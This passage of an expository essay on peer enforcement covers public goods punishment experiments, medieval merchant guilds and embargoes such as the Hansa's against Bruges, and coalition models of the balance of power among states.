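The hope of better treatment later cannot explain all this punishment, because players punished much as before in two further sessions where no one met the same player twice. Fehr and Gächter think anger was the motive. They asked 33 other people how they would feel about a group member who contributed 2 when the rest had contributed between 14 and 18, and the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter 2002), which reports a later experiment, calls the behaviour altruistic because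 the punisher pays and the benefit goes to whoever meets the offender next. An angry peer punishes without calculating whether p × b exceeds c, which is why second-order free-riding did less damage than the theory predicts.

### Fines with and without an agreement

Players in those experiments could not talk, so they had to infer from the fines what the others expected. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared sanctions alone, communication alone and the two combined. Their players shared a common-pool resource whose return fell when the group invested too much in it. A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another between 10 and 80 cents. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, later summarised the results for players with 25 tokens a round, as a share of the most that a group could have earned:

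| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fines | −3% | −3% |
| Fines only | 39% | gains wiped out |
| Talk before every round, no fines | 62% | 62% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

Talk alone did far better than fines alone, although players learned only the group's total and could not tell who had broken a promise. They scolded the unknown cheat, who often returned to the agreed level. About 13% of decisions still broke the agreement. Adding fines to a single discussion raised the net return only from 62% to 69%. This comparison probably understates what fines added, because one discussion before the fines is a weaker treatment than a discussion before every round.

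The researchers also invited experienced players back and let them decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four of six groups agreed on a plan and on fines. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements 4% of the time. The two groups that made no such agreement earned 56% and defected 42% of the time. The groups chose for themselves whether to adopt fines, so the more cooperative ones may have been more likely to agree.

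It makes sense that talk helps so much, because players learn from it which equilibrium the group is aiming for. Discussion fills the role of Bowles and Gintis's missing choreographer. Players also learn what counts as a violation, so anyone fined knows they broke a rule and didn't just displease someone.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

Even in Ostrom's experiments, some players who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on those they suspected of fining them, who were the people who had kept the rule. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, measured how common such misdirected punishment is. In their study, 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities played the same public goods game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the target.

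Students in all 16 cities punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, just as harshly. Students in Boston and Melbourne did this least, and students in Muscat and Athens did it most. Average contributions in Melbourne were 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it. In Muscat they were 10.0 and 9.9, and in Athens 6.4 and 5.7. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions in five of the cities.

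Misdirected punishment raises r and so weakens deterrence, and the data fit this well. In cities where students punished high contributors more, punished free-riders raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received (rank correlation −0.87). They could expect punishment whether or not they contributed more, so they had less reason to change.

Revenge was probably the main motive for punishing cooperators. Across the cities as a whole, students punished cooperators more if they had been punished in the previous round. They did not know who had punished them, but cooperators were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and his co-authors also mention competitiveness. A player who cares mostly about finishing ahead can spend one token to reduce any other player's earnings by three, whether or not that player kept the rule. This motive seems mild among students, but rival firms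 and states ordinarily act on something close to it.

Students punished cooperators more in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion and fare-dodging. This is only a correlation across 16 groups of undergraduates, who may not resemble other people in their countries. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, though, informal sanctions work best alongside good courts and police, which weakens the hope that peer enforcement can replace a missing ruler.

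### Punishing the people who punish

Most of the early experiments did not let punished players retaliate within the round. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, allowed retaliation and found that cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

An earlier draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), describes a third stage, after contributions and punishment, in which players saw who had punished them and could pay to punish that person in return. Only players who had been punished could act at this stage, so nobody could delay a first punishment until it was safe from revenge. Where groups changed every round, players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments, usually with at least as many points as they had received. Average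 contributions were 3.59 tokens without punishment and 3.77 with punishment and revenge. In a control session where nobody could retaliate, punishment raised them from 6.9 to 10.4. Each session had only 12 players, so the effect sizes are rough.

Even infrequent retaliation can discourage punishment. In the five-agent example, a one-in-four risk of a retaliatory harm of 5 adds 1.25 to the punisher's expected loss. A self-interested peer would then punish only if its chance of being decisive were at least 3.25/6, or about 0.54, instead of one third.

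Communication offsets some of this. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) found that groups that could talk contributed and earned more than groups that could not, whether or not players could punish a punisher.

### When some players hit harder

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) tested whether a strong punisher is safe from revenge. They had 120 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Punishing always cost the punisher one unit. A weak player's punishment removed one unit from the partner, and a strong player's removed four. Either player could also sit out a round.

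Players cooperated more with partners who had a strong punishment than with partners who had a weak one. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with strong partners and 70% with weak partners, while strong players cooperated in 84% and 78%, respectively. Strong cooperators punished weak defectors 59% of the time, whereas weak cooperators punished strong defectors 31% of the time. Strong players with weak partners also punished cooperation more often than any other group, in 9% of cases.

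But strong punishers still faced retaliation, from weak players in 21% of opportunities and from strong players in 24%. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher. These rates are uncertain because there were few opportunities to observe, but they suggest that severe penalties provoke more revenge than mild ones, even from players who will lose the exchange. Punishment also did not make defectors more likely to start cooperating. They were most likely to do so when their partner had cooperated, whether or not the partner also punished them.

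A two-player game leaves out the main advantage of peer enforcement, which is that many can act against one. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, found that in a public goods game with unequal punishing power, strong players contributed about as much as weak ones but punished more and earned more. Bone and his co-authors point out that players in that game never learned who had punished them, so the strong players did not have to worry about revenge.

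### Higher contributions, lower earnings

The original experiments and the failures differ in many details, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features together, including group size, number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could talk. They recruited 7,100 people online and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment, across 360 conditions.

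Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered net earnings. On a scale where 0 is a group's earnings if nobody contributes and 1 is its earnings if everybody contributes everything, average net earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments, planned in advance to check the first, contributions rose from 74% to 82% while earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

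The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second round of experiments, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help, and it changed the effects of other features. For example, how much a longer game improved the results of punishment depended on whether players could talk.

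Fehr and Gächter's groups earned more with punishment only after several rounds. Even when agents deal with one another for years, punishment seems to leave them better off only where nobody can take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis had groups play for 30 rounds and found that punishment raised earnings if players could not avenge it. When players could punish whomever they liked and retaliate later, groups did no better on the whole than groups without punishment. Powerful agents that deal with one another for decades can nearly always retaliate later, as these players could.

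### Making the bystanders pay

Anger does not reliably lead people to punish, so researchers have looked for arrangements that would give peers a reason to punish even when they are not angry.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that people punish those who fail to punish. In his computer simulation, a player who defected gained 3 points and made each of the others lose 1. Anyone who saw the defection could give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9. Players who did well had more successors in the next generation. Those who left punishment to others did better, so willingness to punish tended to die out and defection spread. Axelrod then let players punish, on the same terms, anyone who had seen a defection and let it pass. Staying out saved 2 points but risked losing 9, so punishing became worthwhile for a player who faced more than a two-in-nine chance of being punished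 for leniency. In his runs, this established a norm against defection.

The scheme assumes that peers can see who failed to punish, which is harder than seeing who broke the rule. Raalterwoold had the same difficulty when it fined sworn members for keeping quiet. The scheme also assumes that somebody will punish the lenient, which is another job that each peer would rather leave to others. Axelrod avoided this regress by giving each player a single level of vengefulness, so that those who punished defectors punished bystanders just as readily. Guilds had to create that link deliberately, by penalising members who broke a boycott. Axelrod's result is also fragile. When José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005, they could get the opposite result by running it for longer or changing minor assumptions. Finally, a peer who stays out because he doubts that the accused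 is guilty looks just like a second-order free-rider. If the others punish him for it, everybody has a reason to join in on a false accusation, which raises r.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles suggested in 2010 that peers punish only when enough others will join them. In their model, each member first decides whether to signal, at some loss to himself, that he is ready to punish. If the number of signals reaches a threshold, those who signalled punish defectors together. Otherwise they hold back, so no one wastes effort punishing a defector he cannot deter alone.

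In the five-agent example, three peers could each announce that they will punish if two others do. Each is then decisive, because if one withdraws, the other two hold back and the offender carries on. So p is 1, and punishing is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to each of them. The fourth peer still benefits without punishing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles accept this, and in their model people who punish can coexist with people who never do. They assume that the burden on each punisher falls as more take part, which is plausible when a crowd confronts one offender but less so for a trade boycott. They also assume that people who signal will follow through. At least the inclination to punish alongside others seems to be real. In *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, Molleman and colleagues (2019) found that many people would rather punish when somebody else does too.

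A third approach has everybody pay in advance. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested it in 1986 with 48 groups of four. Besides contributing to the common pot, players could pay into a separate punishment fund. Each payment slightly raised the fine on whoever had contributed least to the pot, so a player could make a difference without being the decisive third punisher. No player had to pick a target or confront anyone, so there was nobody in particular to take revenge on. But the fund is also a public good, and a selfish player would leave it to the others. Yamagishi found that people who distrusted their group were still willing to pay into the fund once they had seen that goodwill alone would not work. In 2010, Karl Sigmund and colleagues published a model in which a common fund displaces individual punishment only if it also fines those who do not pay into it.

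That power turns a pooled fund into a ruler. As long as members can stop paying, or dismiss whoever spends the money, the enforcer is their employee, much like the guards of the *huertas*, and the members are still holding one another to the rule. Once the enforcer can collect from a member who refuses to pay, and the members can no longer dismiss it, the arrangement is third-party enforcement. The members have then solved second-order free-riding by creating a state, which someone must in turn restrain. Among sovereign states or the largest companies, creating such an enforcer may also be impossible, because the members that most need restraining are the ones most able to refuse.

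### What students playing for small change can show

No player in Fehr and Gächter's or Ostrom's experiments could ruin another. Fehr and Gächter's players earned about $34 each for two hours, and the largest fine Ostrom's experimenters imposed was 80 cents.

The laboratory also meets most of the other conditions for peer enforcement. In the basic public goods game, the software shows every contribution to everyone, so q is close to 1. It also deducts the fines itself, so offenders cannot hide their money, fight the collector or have a friend cover their losses. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether peers will pay to punish and whether they choose the right target, but little evidence about whether punishment would succeed against someone strong enough to resist.

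Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to punish. Fehr and Gächter begin with the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought people who pushed in, and one shot a man dead. Anger can evidently still drive people to punish when the stakes are high, though hardly anyone would want to rely on such violence to enforce rules. Nikiforakis mentions an opposite case, in which governments were reluctant to punish countries that refused to sign the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Bone and his co-authors cite a field study of littering in which people who had not confronted a litterer most often gave fear of retaliation as their reason. If that fear deters people even over litter, the anger that drives punishment in the laboratory will probably not lead a government to enter a trade war.

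Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) came somewhat closer to modelling serious harm with a game in which punishment left both the punisher and the target with less to invest in later rounds. A group's first contributions strongly predicted how well it would do overall when players could not punish, but not when they could, so early mistakes and goodwill mattered less. Even in this game, though, no player could permanently eliminate another and take over what he had.

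Governments and companies also decide differently from individuals. Officials usually impose sanctions through committees and budgets, some time after the offence, and may feel little anger by then. Experimenters have made language models play public goods games too, but AI systems may have nothing like anger. For such agents, the calculation p × b ≥ c is likely to be a better guide than it was for students. If punishing could draw a state into a war or lose a merchant his best market, c may exceed b. A promise from others to join can raise p only to 1, so the peer would still stay out unless acting together also lowered c for each of them.

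## Acting together against a strong violator: medieval merchants and rulers

Peers who are all willing to accept a loss to punish a violator can still fail to do it together. They may act at different times, disagree about who did wrong, or each wait for another to start. These failures matter most when the violator is too strong for any of them to hurt alone, as a ruler was for the foreign merchants in his city. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant at Boston, in England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put the lender and five others in the stocks, and stole their money and silver cups. A ruler could allow such attacks or seize foreign merchants' goods himself, and the merchants could rarely bring an army against him.

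Merchants could stay away, though, and the ruler would lose the taxes they paid. In 1994 the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model of when the threat of staying away would protect merchants. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006) restates the model and compares it with the history of German traders in Bruges.

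### What a ruler loses when one merchant leaves

Suppose x merchants visit a city each year and trade goods worth f(x) in total. Trade grows with the number of merchants up to x*, where one more or one fewer makes almost no difference. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast call x* the efficient volume of trade. For each unit of value traded, the city collects a tax τ and spends k on protecting the merchants, so with x* merchants it keeps (τ − k)f(x*) a year. The ruler values income a year from now at δ times its value today. An income of 1 every year from next year on is therefore worth γ = δ/(1 − δ) to him now.

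Suppose 100 merchants trade goods worth 10,000, with f(x) = 200x − x². The tax is 10% of the value traded, protection costs 4%, and δ is 0.9, so γ is 9. A ruler who leaves one merchant unprotected saves 4, which is 4% of that merchant's 100 in trade. His loss depends on which merchants stay away afterwards.

| Who stays away | Yearly trade afterwards | Ruler's loss (present value) | Against a gain of 4 |
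|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 9,999 | 0.54 | fails |
| The victim and one friend | 9,996 | 2.16 | fails |
| The victim and two friends | 9,991 | 4.86 | deters |
| Everyone | 0 | 5,400 | deters |

One departure costs the ruler so little because the other 99 merchants take over nearly all of the lost business. In this example, three departures are enough to deter the ruler, but the number needed rises with the number of merchants. If 10,000 smaller merchants shared the same trade, 28 of them would have to leave over the mistreatment of one. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast treat merchants as so numerous and so small that no fixed number of the victim's friends could deter the ruler by leaving.

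A guild that can call everyone away changes the calculation. In the model, the guild discovers the abuse with a probability at least as large as the share of merchants abused. A ruler who abuses a share ε of them saves εkf(x*), and with probability ε or more he loses γ(τ − k)f(x*). Both ε and f(x*) cancel, so the threat deters him when

k ≤ γ(τ − k).

The left side is what the ruler saves by not protecting one unit of trade, and the right side is the present value of everything he would otherwise keep from that unit in later years. In the example, 0.04 is far below 0.54. The guild needs very little information for this to work. Even if it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of learning that the ruler robbed one merchant (q = 0.01), m × h is 5,400, so the ruler's expected loss is 54 and his gain is only 4.

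Whether merchants need a guild depends on what the ruler gains from an abuse. Harbord and von der Fehr point out in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011) that the model assumes neglecting one merchant saves an average share of the protection budget, although his absence barely changes the volume of trade. If the city saved only the extra cost of protecting him, it would save 0.04 in the example and lose 0.54, so his own withdrawal would be enough to deter it. But they add that the original conclusion that merchants need a guild still holds if the ruler takes their goods. Some rulers did this, including the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, who confiscated the property of many Genoese traders in 1340.

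### Why a loose boycott leaks

Announcing an embargo would be enough to keep merchants away if they all expected the ruler to rob anyone who came during it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast show that this is an equilibrium but do not find it convincing, because a ruler who is short of trade would rather welcome the few who come.

He can also credibly promise not to rob them. With only ten merchants left in the example, each handles goods worth 190 instead of 100. The ruler could cut the tax from 10% to about 4.5% and still gain more by keeping each merchant than by robbing him. Even at the old tax, up to 96 merchants could trade safely, protected only by the threat that each would leave if robbed. An embargo that this many merchants ignore costs the ruler 8.64 in present value. He would gain 12 by abusing three merchants, so he would do it even if he were certain that the guild would find out.

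Merchants did not always join one another's boycotts. *Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2003) reports that when the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 after its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. They competed with the Pisans, so the boycott left them more business.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast thought that a guild could stop such leaks if it could take something away from its own members. Local guilds usually held exclusive trading rights in their home towns, so a member who ignored an embargo abroad could lose his living at home. Flemish rules of 1240 barred anyone who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants. They also fined anyone who broke this exclusion five shillings, an early version of Axelrod's punishment for people who fail to punish.

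Genoa watched its merchants closely during its embargo on Tabriz. In 1343 a trader named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China, left his goods with his companions and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the city's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him onto that road and he had carried no merchandise.

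### Three embargoes against Bruges

German merchants in Bruges belonged to a Kontor, an association that any German trader could join on arrival. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, they moved their business to nearby Aardenburg, and most of the other foreign merchants left with them. Two years later Bruges agreed to better terms and the merchants returned. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif attributes the difference to organisation, because the Kontor could not control German merchants outside Bruges, who could have come to trade during the next embargo.

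The German towns gained that hold over the following decades. In 1284 they embargoed Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and when Bremen refused to take part, they shut its merchants out of every Kontor. In 1307 the Germans left Bruges again, this time alone, and stayed away until 1309. Bruges then kept its word, and trade in Flanders grew for about fifty years.

By 1358 the towns were acting together as the Hansa, or Hanseatic League. They embargoed Bruges for refusing to compensate them for losses in the war between England and France, and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne and Kampen. Cologne, a member of the League, refused, but Kampen, which was not a member, accepted. Bruges gave in two years later.

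This sequence fits the theory well, because Bruges behaved better as the Germans became better organised. But it is the history of one group, and something other than the threat of expulsion may have kept towns in the embargoes. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, note that Bremen did not apply to rejoin for 74 years. Its merchants had their own privileges in England, Flanders and Scandinavia, and traded successfully without the Hansa. They also find no other case of the Hansa expelling a town for refusing to join an embargo. When the Prussian towns stayed out of an embargo on Flanders in 1388, the Hansa deliberately did not expel them.

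Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that guilds didn't need to coerce their members into keeping an embargo, because the guilds promised to end it once the ruler compensated the victims. A ruler who plans to pay compensation next month and recover all his trade has no reason to treat a lone embargo-breaker well this month, so he robs the merchant. Merchants foresee this and stay away voluntarily. Bruges repeatedly paid compensation, including 11,100 Flemish pounds in 1392 for goods it had confiscated.

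Their explanation does not fit all of the same history. Instead of robbing the Prussian merchants who kept trading in 1388, Flanders gave them special concessions, much as the theory of leaky boycotts would predict. An offer of compensation also does not guarantee good behaviour later. Von der Fehr and Harbord cite Tabriz, whose ruler promised in 1344 to repay the Genoese, as a success for the strategy. But Greif reports that when the merchants returned, robbers attacked them, killed many and took goods worth 200,000 lire.

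Even so, the incomplete embargo of 1388 led Bruges to make its largest payment up to that time. A coalition can evidently succeed without some of its members if the rest matter enough to the violator.

### Traders who would not hire a cheat

Greif had earlier described the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and seemed to manage without a guild. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could steal part of the proceeds and blame a poor market. Greif argued that the traders hired one another as agents and that none of them would hire a man who had cheated any other member.

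Merchants whom the agent had not cheated would still have a selfish reason to avoid him. Suppose an agent could steal 10 from a cargo. An agent in good standing would lose other work worth 8 by stealing, so his employer needs to offer only another 2 in future pay to keep him honest. An agent whom everyone already shuns has no other work to lose, so an employer would have to offer the full 10. Refusing to hire a known cheat therefore saves money, which makes the cost of punishing, c, negative. This solves second-order free-riding more neatly than fining bystanders does, provided everyone hears of the cheating and a substitute agent is available.

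The evidence comes mostly from letters that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in old Cairo. The economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie deny that these letters show any such coalition. They argue that the Maghribis combined reputation with courts, much as European merchants did, and that no document shows the whole group punishing a cheat. Greif says in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that Edwards and Ogilvie changed their case as he answered it. By his account, they argued in 2008 that courts were the main means of enforcement, in 2009 that courts worked alongside reputation, and in 2012 that the evidence was too thin to show which mattered more.

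Much of the argument concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Greif wrote that after someone accused Abūn of embezzling another Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the accusation was made in a court of law, that it concerned robbing the government, and that the supposed victim, whom the letter calls an elder, may not have been a trader. They also think that gossip only supplemented the legal process, and that the known reprimand came from 315 miles away, not from Sicily.

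Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies by examining the wording of the letters. A translator rendered *majlis* as "court", but the word could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. Abūn feared that rumours would reach the government, but he was not in trouble with it. The letter calls two other known traders elders, and the historian Moshe Gil traced the disputed money to a Maghribi trader from Sicily. Abūn complained elsewhere that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. Greif also finds only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones, in the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite.

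Greif's reading of the Abūn case seems stronger, since people Abūn had not wronged plainly made him suffer. But this one case does not prove that a whole community acted together, and it cannot show how often that happened. The count of lawsuits is also weak evidence, because the documents come from a synagogue's storeroom, which is unlikely to hold many records of Muslim courts. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts to settle debts, register agreements and make misconduct public, so the remaining dispute is largely about how much each institution contributed to enforcement.

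The case also shows a weakness of punishment by reputation. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or finding associates. If he was innocent, the other traders punished a man who had kept the rule, and they had no procedure for ending the punishment.

### A judge without any force

Gossip works less well among strangers. Masten and Prufer (2014) describe how, between roughly the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, long-distance trade outgrew the reach of Europe's small, fragmented governments. Merchants are often said to have governed themselves through the law merchant, a body of commercial custom that private judges applied. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modeled how such a judge could keep strangers honest without the power to seize people or property.

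The judge in their model keeps a list of traders who have not paid his judgments. Before a deal, each trader can pay a small fee to ask whether the other is on the list. A trader who asked and was then cheated can complain, and the judge can award him damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, his name goes on the list, and nobody who checks it will trade honestly with him again.

Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 1, the fee is 0.1 and γ is again 9. Staying off the list is then worth 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. If cheating brings an extra 2 and the judge awards damages of 3, a cheat would pay the damages rather than lose 8.1. Because the damages exceed the extra 2, he gains nothing by cheating. Traders pay the fee because the judge hears complaints only from those who checked the list first, and a trader's partner knows that he has no remedy if he skips the check. Each trader therefore helps enforce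 the blacklist by protecting himself.

The list is an example of what Kandori called a label, and it works only if the judge is honest. Historians also doubt that medieval fairs ran on information alone. Stephen Sachs studied the surviving court rolls of the fair at St Ives, in England, from 1270 to 1324. Von der Fehr and Harbord report that he found no sign that merchants as a group threatened cheats or debtors with ostracism. The court at St Ives belonged to the Abbot of Ramsey, whose officers could seize a debtor's goods, so traders there had third-party enforcement.

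### A line that everyone can see

Merchants who are ready to act together still have to agree on when to act. One merchant might see a toll as robbery while another sees it as an ordinary charge. In 1261 merchants from five towns in and around Flanders agreed to stop trading with anyone in England who sold them bad wool and refused to make amends. They appointed one man in each town to judge complaints. The terms that Bruges accepted in 1360 were very detailed, so that neither side could reinterpret them to suit itself.

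Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the same difficulty among a ruler's own subjects. The ruler takes 3 units from one of two groups. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist, and each group loses 1 by resisting. Joint resistance would leave the victims 2 better off but the other group 1 worse off, so the other group would not resist if this happened only once. The ruler could make sure of that by giving it part of the proceeds.

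If the game continues, the second group may help now because it will need help later. But it will help only if it believes that the ruler has done wrong and that the victims will resist too. When the groups disagree about the limits of the ruler's power, each has reason to fear resisting alone. A ruler can exploit this by keeping to acts that the groups disagree about, or by abusing only one group at a time. If both groups accept a public rule, such as a charter or a constitution, each knows when the other will act.

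Weingast applied this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The two main parties, the Whigs and the Tories, had disagreed about what the Crown was allowed to do, and the king could mistreat one with the other's support. James II turned both against him. After removing him, they wrote down what a king must not do, which made it easier for them to unite against the next offence. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to collective punishment in general, which they think needs an institution that states what deserves punishment in rules that are clear, stable, open and universal.

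Many constitutions draw clear lines that rulers cross without trouble. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* raises this objection and proposes that the officials who must carry out a ruler's orders restrain him more than citizens at large do. But officials must also coordinate, because one who refuses an order alone may lose his post. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, suggest that well-publicised human rights law can help, because each official can then tell which orders the others are likely to refuse. On either account, a clear rule helps only people who already have the means and some reason to resist.

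### Guilds and rulers against everyone else

Dessí and Ogilvie argue that the guild model, in which guilds protected merchants from rulers, is wrong about what guilds were for. Most merchant guilds were local and never traded abroad on any scale, so the danger from foreign rulers cannot explain why they existed. Guilds fought one another over privileges, sometimes violently, rather than making trade safer. Most trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, so a ruler who mistreated one could usually rely on the others for trade. Guilds everywhere also gave rulers money, loans and military help in return for monopolies, which the model does not explain.

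They offer a different model, in which a ruler wants to tax local trade but cannot tell good years from bad. Suppose trade can yield 100 in tax in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. A collector who knows which kind of year it is can hand over 60 every year and keep the other 40 in good years. The collector is too poor to pay the ruler for this privilege in advance. A guild of merchants can pay the ruler 20 beforehand and 60 afterwards, which gives him the full average of 80. In return, he lets the guild keep other merchants out of the trade and charge customers a higher, monopoly price.

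In this account the guild disciplines its members just as effectively as in Greif's, but for a different purpose. In the thirteenth century the guild at Leicester threatened to expel any member who did business with a certain Flemish merchant, because he had broken the guild's monopoly on wool in the surrounding countryside. Ogilvie (2014) concludes in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds let merchants and political elites enrich themselves at the expense of the rest of the economy.

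Greif replies that a pure cartel theory cannot explain why powerful rulers invited foreign merchants to organise. Edward I of England complained in 1283 that merchants were staying away because their property was not safe. Such a ruler gains by making it easier for merchants to punish him, because they will then trust him and come. Trade also often grew after merchants obtained security, whereas a cartel should have reduced it. Genoese trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before an agreement of 1161, and then rose to 1,057.

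The growth in trade is stronger evidence for Greif's claim that security mattered than for his claim about guilds. By his own account, the agreement of 1161 held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies. Dessí and Ogilvie point out that rulers also gave guarantees to individual merchants, and that nobody has shown that guarantees to guilds worked better. They answer the question about foreign guilds by arguing that a ruler had reason to support them as well, because an entrenched local guild could bargain harder with him.

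Both theories can be true of the same guild at different times, and Greif accepts something close to this. Once the Hansa had secured its members' rights, it used its strength to crush competitors.

### What remains if the critics are right

The critics' history does not refute the reasoning about embargoes. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast showed that a ruler who can choose his victims has little to fear if only a few merchants leave, and that those who stay during a boycott become more valuable to him. The embargo breaches that Dessí and Ogilvie describe are therefore to be expected where no organisation could bind all the merchants. The history also leaves Weingast's point about public rules intact, because that point does not depend on what any guild did.

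The case for peer enforcement would lose much of its historical support. Guilds would no longer be evidence that it made commerce in general safer, and the Maghribis would no longer be evidence that a trading community can do without courts. Peer enforcement would also have protected far fewer people than Greif's account implies. The threat of an embargo gives a ruler reason to respect the merchants who can impose one, but not the townspeople who have to buy from the guild at its prices.

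The critics also point out how much the guilds relied on rulers at home. A guild could punish a member who broke an embargo by taking away his trading rights in his own town, which the town's ruler had granted to the guild. Merchants who resisted one ruler therefore relied on the authority of another. States that unite against a dominant neighbour have no higher authority that can punish a member for making a separate peace.

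## What comparable power means: coalitions against dominant states

Peers can restrain a state that is stronger than any one of them if enough of them would fight it together, so comparable power does not require equal power. A state may therefore face real restraint in one decade and none in the next because its peers' willingness to fight together has changed, even though no state's strength has.

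Suppose that three states, A, B and C, have a combined strength of 100, and that the stronger side always wins a war.

| Strength of A, B and C | B and C unite against A | B fights A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 60 against 40: A loses | 35 against 40: A wins |
| 55, 25, 20 | 45 against 55: A wins | 25 against 55: A wins |

With 40, 35 and 25, any two states outweigh the third. Their power is comparable if each pair would in fact unite, but if C stands aside, B cannot stop A. With 55, 25 and 20, A outweighs both of the others, and no amount of solidarity between them helps. In general, let rᵢ be the strength of state i, and let Kᵢ be the combined strength of the states that would actually fight it. Power is comparable when

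Kᵢ > rᵢ for every state i.

A state may not be able to use all its strength in a fight. Allies who distrust each other might waste a third of their effort, in which case B and C's 60 counts for only 40 and A can hold them off. Similarly, if A must use a fifth of its 55 to guard conquered provinces, it attacks with 44, and B and C can stop it with 45.

As with the two groups in Weingast's model, B's resistance achieves nothing unless C joins, so each has good reason to wait for the other.

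### When every state survives

The political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose asked in *The Balance of Power* (1989) whether a group of entirely selfish states could all survive. In their model, each state wants as many resources as it can safely get, and nobody enforces agreements. Any coalition with more than half of all resources can take whatever it likes from the other states.

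A state survives in this model if it is essential, meaning that some losing coalition would win if that state joined it. If A and B, with 40 and 35 units, plan to carve up C, which has 25, C can offer A 10 units. A would then have exactly half the total, which is the most it could hope to get from the war, because B would never agree to a division that gave A more than half and let it conquer B too. So A takes the 10 without fighting. The new distribution of 50, 35 and 15 is stable, because B and C together can match A but not beat it, and B will not help A take anything more.

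States that are not essential have nothing to offer potential allies. If four states have 40, 30, 25 and 5 units of power, any two of the larger three have a majority without the smallest, and adding the smallest to a losing coalition never makes it win. The larger states can absorb the smallest even though none of them dominates the others.

Survival is also a much weaker result than peace. C survived by surrendering two fifths of what it owned. Researchers who use this model call a system resource stable if the distribution of resources does not change, and system stable if no state disappears. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a study based on simulations over the internet, explains that resource stability guarantees system stability, but not the reverse. States can fight and take provinces from one another for centuries without any of them disappearing. The balance may also benefit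 only the states strong enough to affect it. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria managed their rivalry partly by dividing all of Poland among themselves.

C's escape also depends on measuring strength accurately. If it had ceded 11 units instead of 10, A would have had 51 and could have conquered everyone. Real governments often misjudge one another's strength by much more than one unit.

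### Waltz's claim and the historical record

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international politics, argued in 1979 that states in a world without a ruler tend to balance against any state that threatens to dominate. To survive, they arm themselves, copy the leader's methods and form alliances, and a balance of power results whether or not anyone intended one. In 1993 he wrote that "hegemony leads to balance" and that it had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

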